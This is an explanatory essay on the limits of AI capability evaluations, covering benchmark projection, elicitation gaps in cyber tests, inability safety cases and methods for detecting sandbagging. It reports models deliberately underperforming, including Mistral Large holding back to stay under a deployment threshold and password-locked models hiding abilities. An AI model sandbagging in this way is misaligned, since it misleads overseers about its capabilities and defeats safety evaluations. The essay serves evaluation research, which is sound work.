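A benchmark can arguably serve as an engineering tool without anyone defining the ability it measures, as long as its scores roughly track later performance. Jo and Wilson accept that such tools are legitimate but answer that using one still involves assumptions about which differences in results matter. The case for leaving the ability undefined is persuasive when a developer compares this week's version of a model with last week's. It is much weaker when a regulator uses the same score to judge whether the model is dangerous, because the regulator cannot say what a high or low score implies without saying what the benchmark measures.

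### A chain from a benchmark to a use

A sound claim about an ability may still not hold for a particular use. Reynolds calls any extension from observed cases to unobserved ones a projection, and projectibility is the question of whether the evidence supports it for a stated target and purpose. To check whether two studies can form a chain, he compares the end of one with the start of the next on the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

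His main example is an invented law firm in Ontario. A developer reports that its model scores highly on legal questions that come with all the necessary documents. The firm is considering a product, built on this model, that searches a legal database and drafts a memo for a lawyer to review. An argument from the benchmark score to the firm's use of the product goes from the benchmark's questions to more questions of that kind, then to drafts on the firm's own requests, then to memos after review, and finally to later versions of the product. Along the way, the system changes from a model alone to a model with a database and a lawyer, and the outcome changes from a correct answer to a memo without serious defects.

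The firm tests the product on 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice a dismissed employee should receive. It repeats the test with irrelevant cases added to the search results. It will accept the product for a type of request only if the upper 95% bound on the share of defective memos after review is below 3% and no memo contains an untraceable citation. Reynolds supplies these invented results:

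| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | One-sided 95% bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | accept |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | undecided |
| Notice periods | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | reject |
| Any request, later version of the product | no data | no data | none | undecided |

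The firm now has good evidence for using the product on termination clauses. But because it tested only one product, it has not learned whether higher benchmark scores go with fewer defects. To find out, it would have to run several systems with different scores on the same requests. In Reynolds's terms, the local test has replaced the inference from the benchmark. This makes the firm's decision easier, since it no longer needs to know whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general.

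A firm that relied on other people's studies could be misled even if every study was sound. Suppose a model answers 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the product's drafts. Suppose also that the product overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases. A fifth of the final memos would then be defective. Both reported figures would still be true, because neither study measured omissions.

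The chain can also fail when the two studies match on all five points. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft and Z the state of the final memo. To predict final memos from benchmark scores, the firm needs

$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_d P(Z\mid D=d,\,B)\,P(D=d\mid B)$$

A study of reviewers may report only P(Z | D), the result of review averaged over all systems. In a hypothetical example, two systems each write 100 drafts. The high-scoring system produces 10 drafts with omissions, and reviewers catch 5 of them. The low-scoring system produces 40 drafts with invented citations, and reviewers catch them all. Reviewers therefore catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If a firm applies this rate to both systems, it will expect 1 defective draft from the high-scoring system and 4 from the low-scoring one to get past review. The actual numbers are 5 and 0, so the firm would choose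 the wrong system.

### What a finite number of tests can certify

Some limits on extending a score to untested tasks have been proved mathematically. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a limited number of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. It first considers m environments, such as different kinds of customer, in which different cases are common. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average error in every environment to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that any estimate is further off. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to m/ε², so the evaluator can't do much better than testing each environment separately.

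If the environments overlap, one sample can serve for all of them. The evaluator draws cases from a single mixture q. To estimate the error in environment i, where case z has probability pᵢ(z), the evaluator gives each case the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z), so that cases common in that environment count for more. The number of tests that suffices is

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad V=\inf_q\max_i\chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q)$$

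The O means "up to a constant factor". The quantity χ² is the variance of the weights. It is zero if an environment is identical to the mixture and grows as the two diverge. V is the value for the worst-covered environment under the best possible mixture.

Suppose there are 1,000 environments, and each consists of a different half of one common pool of cases. If the evaluator draws evenly from the pool, every weight is either 2 or 0, and V is at most 1. With ε and δ both at 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 8,000 tests, compared with 400,000 for m/ε².

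This guarantee holds for any model because it depends only on how the evaluator draws the cases. But every case that can occur in an environment must have some chance of being sampled. If the security exercises could never include a commercial program, calculating the weight for such a program would require dividing by zero. The evaluator then couldn't certify the model's success rate on commercial programs with any number of exercises, unless they also assumed something about how the two kinds of task are related.

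A sample can estimate an average, but a regulator may want to know that a model never fails, or fails on no more than a few inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the model's responses, cannot in general establish this. Their proof is about Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that here turn n binary digits into a single one. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and an output of 1 counts as a failure. The tester may choose up to T inputs, each in the light of earlier results. If

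$$T\,(2M+1)\le 2^{\,n-2}$$

then no method can estimate the number of failures to within M, with a probability of at least two-thirds, for every circuit of a given moderate size.

The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs in a random position. Under the condition above, a tester has at least a three-quarters chance of missing the block. If the tester misses it, the two circuits give identical test results, so whatever failure count the tester reports will be wrong by more than M for one of them. Assuming the model is simple does not help, because the faulty circuit only has to check whether its input lies between two numbers. With inputs of 40 binary digits, there are about a trillion possible inputs, and even 2.7 billion tests would not reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one with 101 failures.

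This is consistent with the 3/n rule. If a hundred inputs in a trillion cause failures, a random sample would correctly show that the failure rate is very low, but it could not show that the rate is zero. The difference matters when somebody is likely to search for the failing inputs or has planted them.

Wu and colleagues expect limits similar to the theorem's for neural networks but do not prove them. They prove that no test works for every circuit, which does not establish that a trained model's failures are as well hidden as the block in the proof. Their counterexample is the class of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s among certain chosen digits is odd. Any incorrect parity function disagrees with the correct one on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. A language model's errors could be spread widely like these or concentrated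 in a small block. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one ability to another.

Both results also assume that the evaluator knows the full family of tasks, and the sampling method requires knowing the probability of each case in each environment. Nobody knows the full family or these probabilities for the future uses of a newly released model. Wu and colleagues leave partly unknown families of tasks to later work.

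## What does a failure show?

In the invented test, the model failed 28 of the 40 security exercises. If the exercises were well sampled, the team can estimate how often the model would fail on similar ones under the same conditions. But it might succeed if it had a debugger, ten attempts or more compute. A regulator who wants assurance that a model cannot do something dangerous needs to know whether it also fails under those conditions.

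*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A genuine success shows that the model can do at least that much. After a failure, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they obtained the model's best performance. A better scaffold or further training might turn the failure into a success. The model might also learn the missing skill from material in its prompt, such as a manual that an attacker pastes in.

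### Project Naptime

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark from Meta. One part covers buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of a block of memory and overwrite whatever is next to it. The model received a program's source code and had to reply at once with an input that exploited the flaw, without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber exploitation.

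Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the set-up unrealistically difficult, since human researchers work by forming and testing hypotheses. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model room to reason, a tool for browsing the code, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. It also checked each proposed solution automatically. An attempt could have up to 16 steps. Google reran Meta's original prompt and compared it with Naptime:

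| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 1.00 after ten attempts. Barnett and Thiergart describe the change as a rise from 5% to 71% and then 100% of flaws exploited. This slightly misreads the scores, because they include half marks for an input of roughly the right length. All the points in Google's reruns of the original prompt came from these half marks. GPT-4 Turbo therefore went from no complete exploits in 20 attempts per program to exploiting essentially every program within ten attempts.

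GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the Naptime scaffold. It may have lacked the ability, but Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to combine so many tools. The prompt also held some models back because it omitted the fact that the program contained a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence with that fact raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A scaffold that elicits nearly all of one model's ability can leave a large elicitation gap in another.

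Better elicitation can also produce false successes. On another part of the benchmark, where the model must find an input that crashes a program, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then found that many of the programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. When they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

### Computing time

Newer models need less help with tools, but their results depend heavily on how much computing they are allowed to use. Evaluators usually cap this by limiting the tokens a model can read and write during a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested what happens when the cap is raised. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with a limit of 50 million tokens rather than 10 million.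 Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, calculated for an 80% success rate rather than METR's 50%. Tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a computer network, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, whose horizon on cybersecurity tasks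 rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

More computing raises scores on some tasks but not others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets in advanced mathematics and on command-line tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual budget. A plateau does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because the scaffold may handle long records of earlier work badly, or the model may have too few chances to revise its answer.

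In one version of the experiment, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and could retry up to 999 times. Someone attacking a computer gets similar feedback, because they can see whether the attack works. But a novice following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not find out which step was wrong. An evaluator therefore has to match both the feedback and the budget to what the person of concern would have.

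### How much to believe a failure

These cases show that failures can mislead, but not that they are worthless. Let A mean that the model has the ability and F that it failed the evaluation. Let e be the probability that the elicitation would reveal the ability if the model had it. If a model without the ability always fails, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(\neg A\mid F)}=(1-e)\,\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

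A failure multiplies the odds that the ability is present by 1 − e. If the odds were even beforehand, a failure with e = 0.9 leaves a 9% chance that the model has the ability, while e = 0.5 leaves 33%. If the evaluator was 90% sure beforehand because similar models have the ability, a failure with e = 0.9 still leaves a 47% chance.

GPT-4 Turbo could exploit the programs in Meta's benchmark, but the original prompt produced no complete exploit even in 20 attempts. The chance that this prompt would reveal the ability, e, was close to zero, so the failure was almost no evidence of inability. Repeating the same prompt would not have helped much. If there is initially a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and three teams fail to elicit it with independent methods, each with e = 0.5, that chance falls to 11%. If all three methods miss the ability for the same reason, the chance may fall only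 to about 33%, as it would after one failure.

Barnett and Thiergart claim that a failure is not strong evidence "on its own", which is compatible with this calculation. Evaluators need a value for e to weigh a failure, and their confidence in their own prompts is a poor way to get one. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures can prove inability, but a regulator may accept a sufficiently low probability that the model has the ability, provided that someone has measured e.

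Researchers can estimate e, the probability that their elicitation method reveals an ability a model has, by applying the method to models known to have the ability and counting how often it succeeds. For instance, one team can plant a hidden ability in a model and ask another team to bring it out. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the method would have to succeed in 29 out of 29 independent cases to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that e is at least 0.9, and in 299 out of 299 to support 0.99.

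The known cases must also resemble the unknown one. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that a model trained to hide an ability may do so by a different mechanism than a model that underperforms for other reasons. Such tests can only establish that a method recovers performance somebody has already observed, so they cannot include abilities that nobody has managed to elicit.

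### What people can extract and what the model might do unprompted

The value of e an evaluator needs depends on the threat. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound. This bound applies only to a particular deployment, with a fixed model in a fixed environment, and depends on assumptions the developer has to defend, so the definition conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart less than it seems to. Redwood Research also distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which require different assumptions.

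Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of the model. A red team plays the adversary, and the estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and they can read the same published research on scaffolds and prompts. The developer must repeat the evaluation as those methods improve.

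Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, though they think current evaluations fall well short. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using models without refusal training or by training a model for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. No red team can match everyone who might work on a published model over several years. Evaluators also cannot easily show that they are better than a state's intelligence service, whose abilities are secret.

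Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if something in its deployment brought out dangerous behaviour that the evaluation did not. Comparing human skills is not enough for this estimate, because a model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator discovered. Barnett and Thiergart consider this the more serious form of under-elicitation.

Redwood Research describes two ways to argue for such a bound. In one, a developer prompts a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. The developer then has to list the reasons the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, a reluctance to cause harm or a habit of imitating human limitations. They must also show that the training removed most of these causes and that the rest are unlikely. For example, if the training included some dangerous tasks, it has probably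 removed a general reluctance to cause harm, but it may not have removed underperformance confined to a few important tasks.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if the model would underperform during fine-tuning as well as in the test, the training penalises this, and the penalty changes the model's behaviour. Each condition can fail. For instance, human demonstrations may teach a strategy that suits the model badly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so a model trained to imitate the humans might do worse than one using its own methods.

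### A protocol for trying hard enough

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes its procedure as a checklist for making experiments more rigorous and easier to compare. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws on the protocol and adds practical detail. Together they suggest how the team with 40 security exercises should proceed.

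The team first chooses a baseline, such as the model with a plain prompt, and decides how to analyse the results. It divides the exercises into three non-overlapping sets. The guide suggests 2 to 5 exercises for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, so the team might use 3, 28 and 9.

The team then does a pilot study, in which it runs the model on the exploratory exercises, reads the complete records and fixes obvious faults, such as a tool that never starts or an answer in the wrong format. It also compares the results with the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy may mean the company hosting the model is running a degraded copy, for example one compressed too much.

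The team then uses the tuning exercises to improve performance. It tries prompting the model to plan or break the task into parts, giving it tools and scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It records each change, the reason for it, and how the score changed.

The team runs the final evaluation only after it has settled on a configuration, using exercises it did not look at during tuning. If it tuned and tested on the same exercises, it might select a prompt that happens to suit them and overstate what the model can do on others. Finally, the team reports both the methods that worked and those that failed, so that other researchers can judge how thorough the search was.

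The split leaves only 9 final exercises, so failing them is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Even if it solves none, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 28%. According to the guide, its percentages are rules of thumb, and the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. A team that wants to show inability should therefore start with far more than 40 exercises.

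Following the protocol should raise e, but evaluators still won't know the value of e or when further effort would be pointless. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It is developing a stopping rule for computing time, which is to raise the budget until the model no longer solves harder tasks. There is no comparable rule for prompts or scaffolds, because a new idea may work even after many others have failed.

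Outsiders often cannot tell how hard a developer tried to elicit a capability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers reported about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. The comparison lists none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These companies may have done more than they reported, but readers have little basis for giving weight to any model failures they publish.

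### The inability argument

Developers use failures as evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used such arguments. An inability argument claims that a model could not cause a certain kind of harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. It has five main premises:

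1. The developer has identified the easiest ways in which the model could add to the risk. One is a person without technical expertise using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. The test tasks are good proxies for the abilities those attacks require.
3. In the tests, the model does not raise an attacker to the level of a more skilled one, for example a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
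4. The evaluation followed good practice, including adequate elicitation, so that a poor result is evidence of inability.
5. The developer will monitor new forms of attack after release, revise the argument when circumstances change and respond effectively to new risks.

The evaluations concentrate on the easiest attacks because a model that cannot help with these presumably cannot help with harder ones. But people and models may find different attacks easy. Goemans and colleagues also accept that a developer may be unable to foresee entirely new kinds of attack, so they add monitoring. Monitoring offers less protection when the weights are public, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

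The proxy tasks must not contain obstacles that a real attacker could avoid. AISI encountered this problem when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network part of the exercise, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer checkpoint of the same model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks in full.

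Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, particularly that threat modelling is comprehensive, proxy tasks are valid and elicitation is adequate. They say that many such assumptions cannot currently be justified well.

The weakest premise seems to be that elicitation was adequate. If evaluators miss an attack scenario, their findings about other scenarios still hold, but a poor scaffold or a small token budget can lower every result. Such errors have also been large, as the results for GPT-4 Turbo and AISI's time horizons show. The premise is easier to defend when the concern is misuse by an amateur with a modest budget than when it is misuse by a state. It is hardest to defend when the concern is what the model might do on its own, because the evaluator then has to rule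 out abilities that no person has brought out.

Better elicitation may also reveal that a model has an ability it seemed to lack. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first and abandon them as models cross dangerous thresholds. In cybersecurity, such an argument is already hard to make for a model that can complete a simulated network attack estimated to take an expert 20 hours. Its developer would have to argue instead that safeguards prevent misuse or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm.

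## Can a model that holds back be told from one that lacks the ability?

Better prompts, tools and budgets help only if the model does as well as it can with them, and a model that sandbags deliberately underperforms. In the invented test, such a model might find the flaw in all 40 programs but report only 12. A larger token budget would not raise its score, because it already had enough tokens, and ten more prompts might all fail because the model was still holding back.

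A developer who wants to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on certain tests, but a model may also underperform without anyone intending it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment, designed to see whether models would hold back, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so although nobody had explicitly told it to. There is less sign of the problem in ordinary testing. AISI searched the records of its past testing runs and found no evidence of sandbagging, only some soft refusals and some cases in which a model recognised that it was in a test.

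Sandbagging is difficult to measure because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, it is underperformance relative to a capability that may be unknown. A score of 30% could come from a model that is holding back and could have scored 60%, or from one that can do no better.

### Scores that are too low

Scoring reliably below chance on a multiple-choice test is evidence of ability, because a person has to know the right answers to avoid them that consistently. Someone who knows nothing does about as well as a random guesser. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from symptom validity tests, which neuropsychologists use to detect feigned impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average, and gets 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

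A model can underperform without falling below chance, however. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, told three small models to do badly on 2,000 questions with ten options each. Only Llama 3 8B clearly complied. Its accuracy fell from 38% to 22%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. It had started to favour options in the middle of the list, choosing E about half the time, rather than avoiding correct answers. It still favoured E after Cacioli rotated the options, so it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was E but only 4% when it was A.

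An evaluator could look for this pattern without access to the weights. But it appeared in one small model under one explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often models that aren't holding back produce it. The result was also less clear on individual questions, where the model kept the same letter after the rotation only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming the effect. Cacioli says a more sophisticated model that picked its wrong answers by their content would not leave this pattern.

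### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers usually create a model with a hidden ability by password-locking it, which means training it to underperform unless its prompt contains a particular password. They can measure the model's full ability with the password, then test how much of that ability they can recover by other means. A model that researchers have deliberately given a known property is called a model organism.

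*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover an ability that a model had been trained to show only when given a password, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning, which requires someone to judge the model's answers but not to supply correct ones, also often worked, but less reliably.

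Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, added a type of model organism that is harder to unlock. Training changes how these "circuit-broken" models process information internally without the password, as well as how they answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both types, but steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

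A different team, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tried several methods on the same two types of model. Each type came in two versions, one built from a base model of the Mistral family and one from a model already trained to follow instructions. They obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

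| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the opening words of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

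These results do not support preferring fine-tuning in general. Both forms of prompting did much better on the password-locked models. The team fine-tuned on few demonstrations and the results were erratic, so too little training may explain the gap. When they fine-tuned all the weights of the locked base model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials. No method in the table was best for all four models, so an evaluator who relied on a single method would have underestimated at least one of them.

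Niyigaba and colleagues also propose a method that uses the activity of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed on instruction. They then switched off the heads whose links to their usual group had weakened most. When a Mistral model with 24 billion weights was told to underperform, this raised its accuracy by 12 to 18 points, while switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered it slightly. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most a quarter of a point.

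The method starts from a contrast between honest and dishonest performance, but an evaluator with a new model doesn't know whether that contrast exists. The team used the password-locked models' behaviour with a pre-written opening as a stand-in for honest performance. This works only if the opening already recovers some of the ability.

### The auditing game

In the experiments with password-locked models, the researchers knew that every model had a hidden ability. An evaluator of a new model does not know this, and must detect hidden abilities without wrongly flagging models that have none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested both skills in a contest between two teams drawn from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

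The red team prepared five models. The blue team, which did not know how they were made, had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, code completion, difficult science questions, capture-the-flag security exercises and tic-tac-toe. The two sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Each had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one task when given the right password. The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. The blue team also had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be honest, for comparison.

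To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and 50% or less for each honest one. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase in which it could not train the models, and 80 for a second phase in which it could. Its estimates were as follows:

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
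| Oak | sandbagged only on security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest, Llama 3.1 8B with inactive layers added | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar, a sandbagging model, should be deployed. Its percentage estimates probably overstate its confidence, because the rules rewarded estimates of at least 90%.

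Reading transcripts produced both missed detections and false alarms. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest. Yew behaved just like the honest comparison model, but the blue team became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. An AI reviewer thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions might be deliberate because it was so close to half.

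Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The blue team looked for unusually large improvements, but honest models also improved, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task. Cedar improved less than Yew. The team's only correct accusation in this phase rested partly on an 8-point rise in Oak's score on the security exercises.

The blue team also used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. It trained them to distinguish a model told to make honest statements from one told to make dishonest ones. The probes gave high deception scores for Cedar on many tasks, and this was probably the best evidence available in the first phase. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they did not work on Oak. The team could not tell which scores to trust, so it gave the probes little weight.

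According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary, Anthropic had a second model grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of Claude Mythos Preview for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. Such a review can catch a model that makes absurd mistakes or writes down its reasons for holding back. In an easier trial game, transcripts exposed one of two sandbagging models, with no false accusations. Cedar shows that a model with clean transcripts may still be sandbagging. But the red team had trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it did not need to reason about whether to do so. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without such training.

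### Recovering the ability without proving that the model hid it

Training worked much better. For each task, the blue team fine-tuned the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to train Oak the same way on the security exercises, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

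The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming, except with Cedar, whose score on the security exercises also rose by 17 points after training on a science question. Training Oak on reasoning puzzles or code completion did not change its score on those exercises, and the blue team wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak to 49%. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests had recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies, but it did not raise any model's score here.

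Honest models also improved after a single demonstration. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. The honest comparison model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

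An invented calculation shows how much such false alarms matter. Let S mean that a model is sandbagging and R that its score rises by 10 points or more after training. Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(\neg S\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(R\mid \neg S)}\cdot\frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}$$

If every sandbagging model shows such a rise, a quarter of other models do too, and one model in 20 is sandbagging, then a model whose score rises has only a 17% chance of being a sandbagger. The size of the rise does not show whether a model was sandbagging either. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so most of the gain from training did not come from hidden ability.

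This confusion matters less to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do. If a single demonstration brings out a dangerous ability, the model needs safeguards whether or not it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the evaluation tasks to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. Whether the model held back deliberately matters for other decisions, such as whether to trust its results on tests where nobody can supply a demonstration.

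There is still little evidence for this remedy. The method recovered the ability of both sandbagging models in the main game, but by the same reasoning as for 29 successes in 29 cases, two successes in two cases support only the claim that it works at least 22% of the time. Both models also came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal may be harder to unlock than a password-locked one, because it might perform well during training and go back to underperforming elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct demonstration to train on.

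### Adding noise to the weights

Evaluators can look for hidden ability without demonstrations by making small random changes to a model's weights. These changes usually damage the model and lower its score. Tice and colleagues reasoned that in a sandbagging model, the changes might disrupt the underperformance before they destroyed the ability, and so raise the score.

They added random noise at 100 strengths, from barely noticeable to strong enough to make the model incoherent, and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. They then calculated an improvement ratio,

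$$\phi=\frac{m}{b}$$

where b is the model's score without noise and m is the best score of any noisy copy. If a model scores 30% and its best noisy copy scores 60%, the ratio is 2.

For honest models, the average ratio on each test ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. For models told to underperform or locked with a password, it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right about 96% of the time on models it had not seen. The model with the highest ratio could have been identified from its low original score alone. Since no score can exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.3 means that the model originally scored below 10% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would usually earn about 25%.

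Tice and colleagues also tested a less artificial case. Mistral Large, a model they had not modified, was told to do its best on a mathematics test. While looking through files, it found a note warning that it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. It then solved only two-thirds of 30 problems, and its written reasoning mentioned needing to stay under the threshold. Two noisy copies solved all 30 and did not mention the note. Their perfect scores are unlikely to be luck, because a model with an independent two-thirds chance on each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts.

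The method did much worse on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it after the game and found an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was not. The ratios varied so much from task to task that, if they were roughly normally distributed, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a non-sandbagged one in only about two out of three comparisons, against one in two by chance. The ratio was typically about 2 in models that were only instructed to underperform. Noise may therefore disrupt obedience to an instruction more easily than it disrupts habits learned in training, though Tice and colleagues found large ratios in two password-locked models.

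Niyigaba and colleagues report uneven results too. On a test of general knowledge, adding noise to a Llama model that had been told to underperform raised its average accuracy from about 17% to 41%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between trials. Noise slightly lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. Niyigaba and colleagues averaged over trials, whereas Tice and colleagues took the best score from many noisy copies. Taking the best score finds more hidden ability, but it also picks up lucky results, and random changes can raise the score of a model that isn't holding back.

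### Recognising a test

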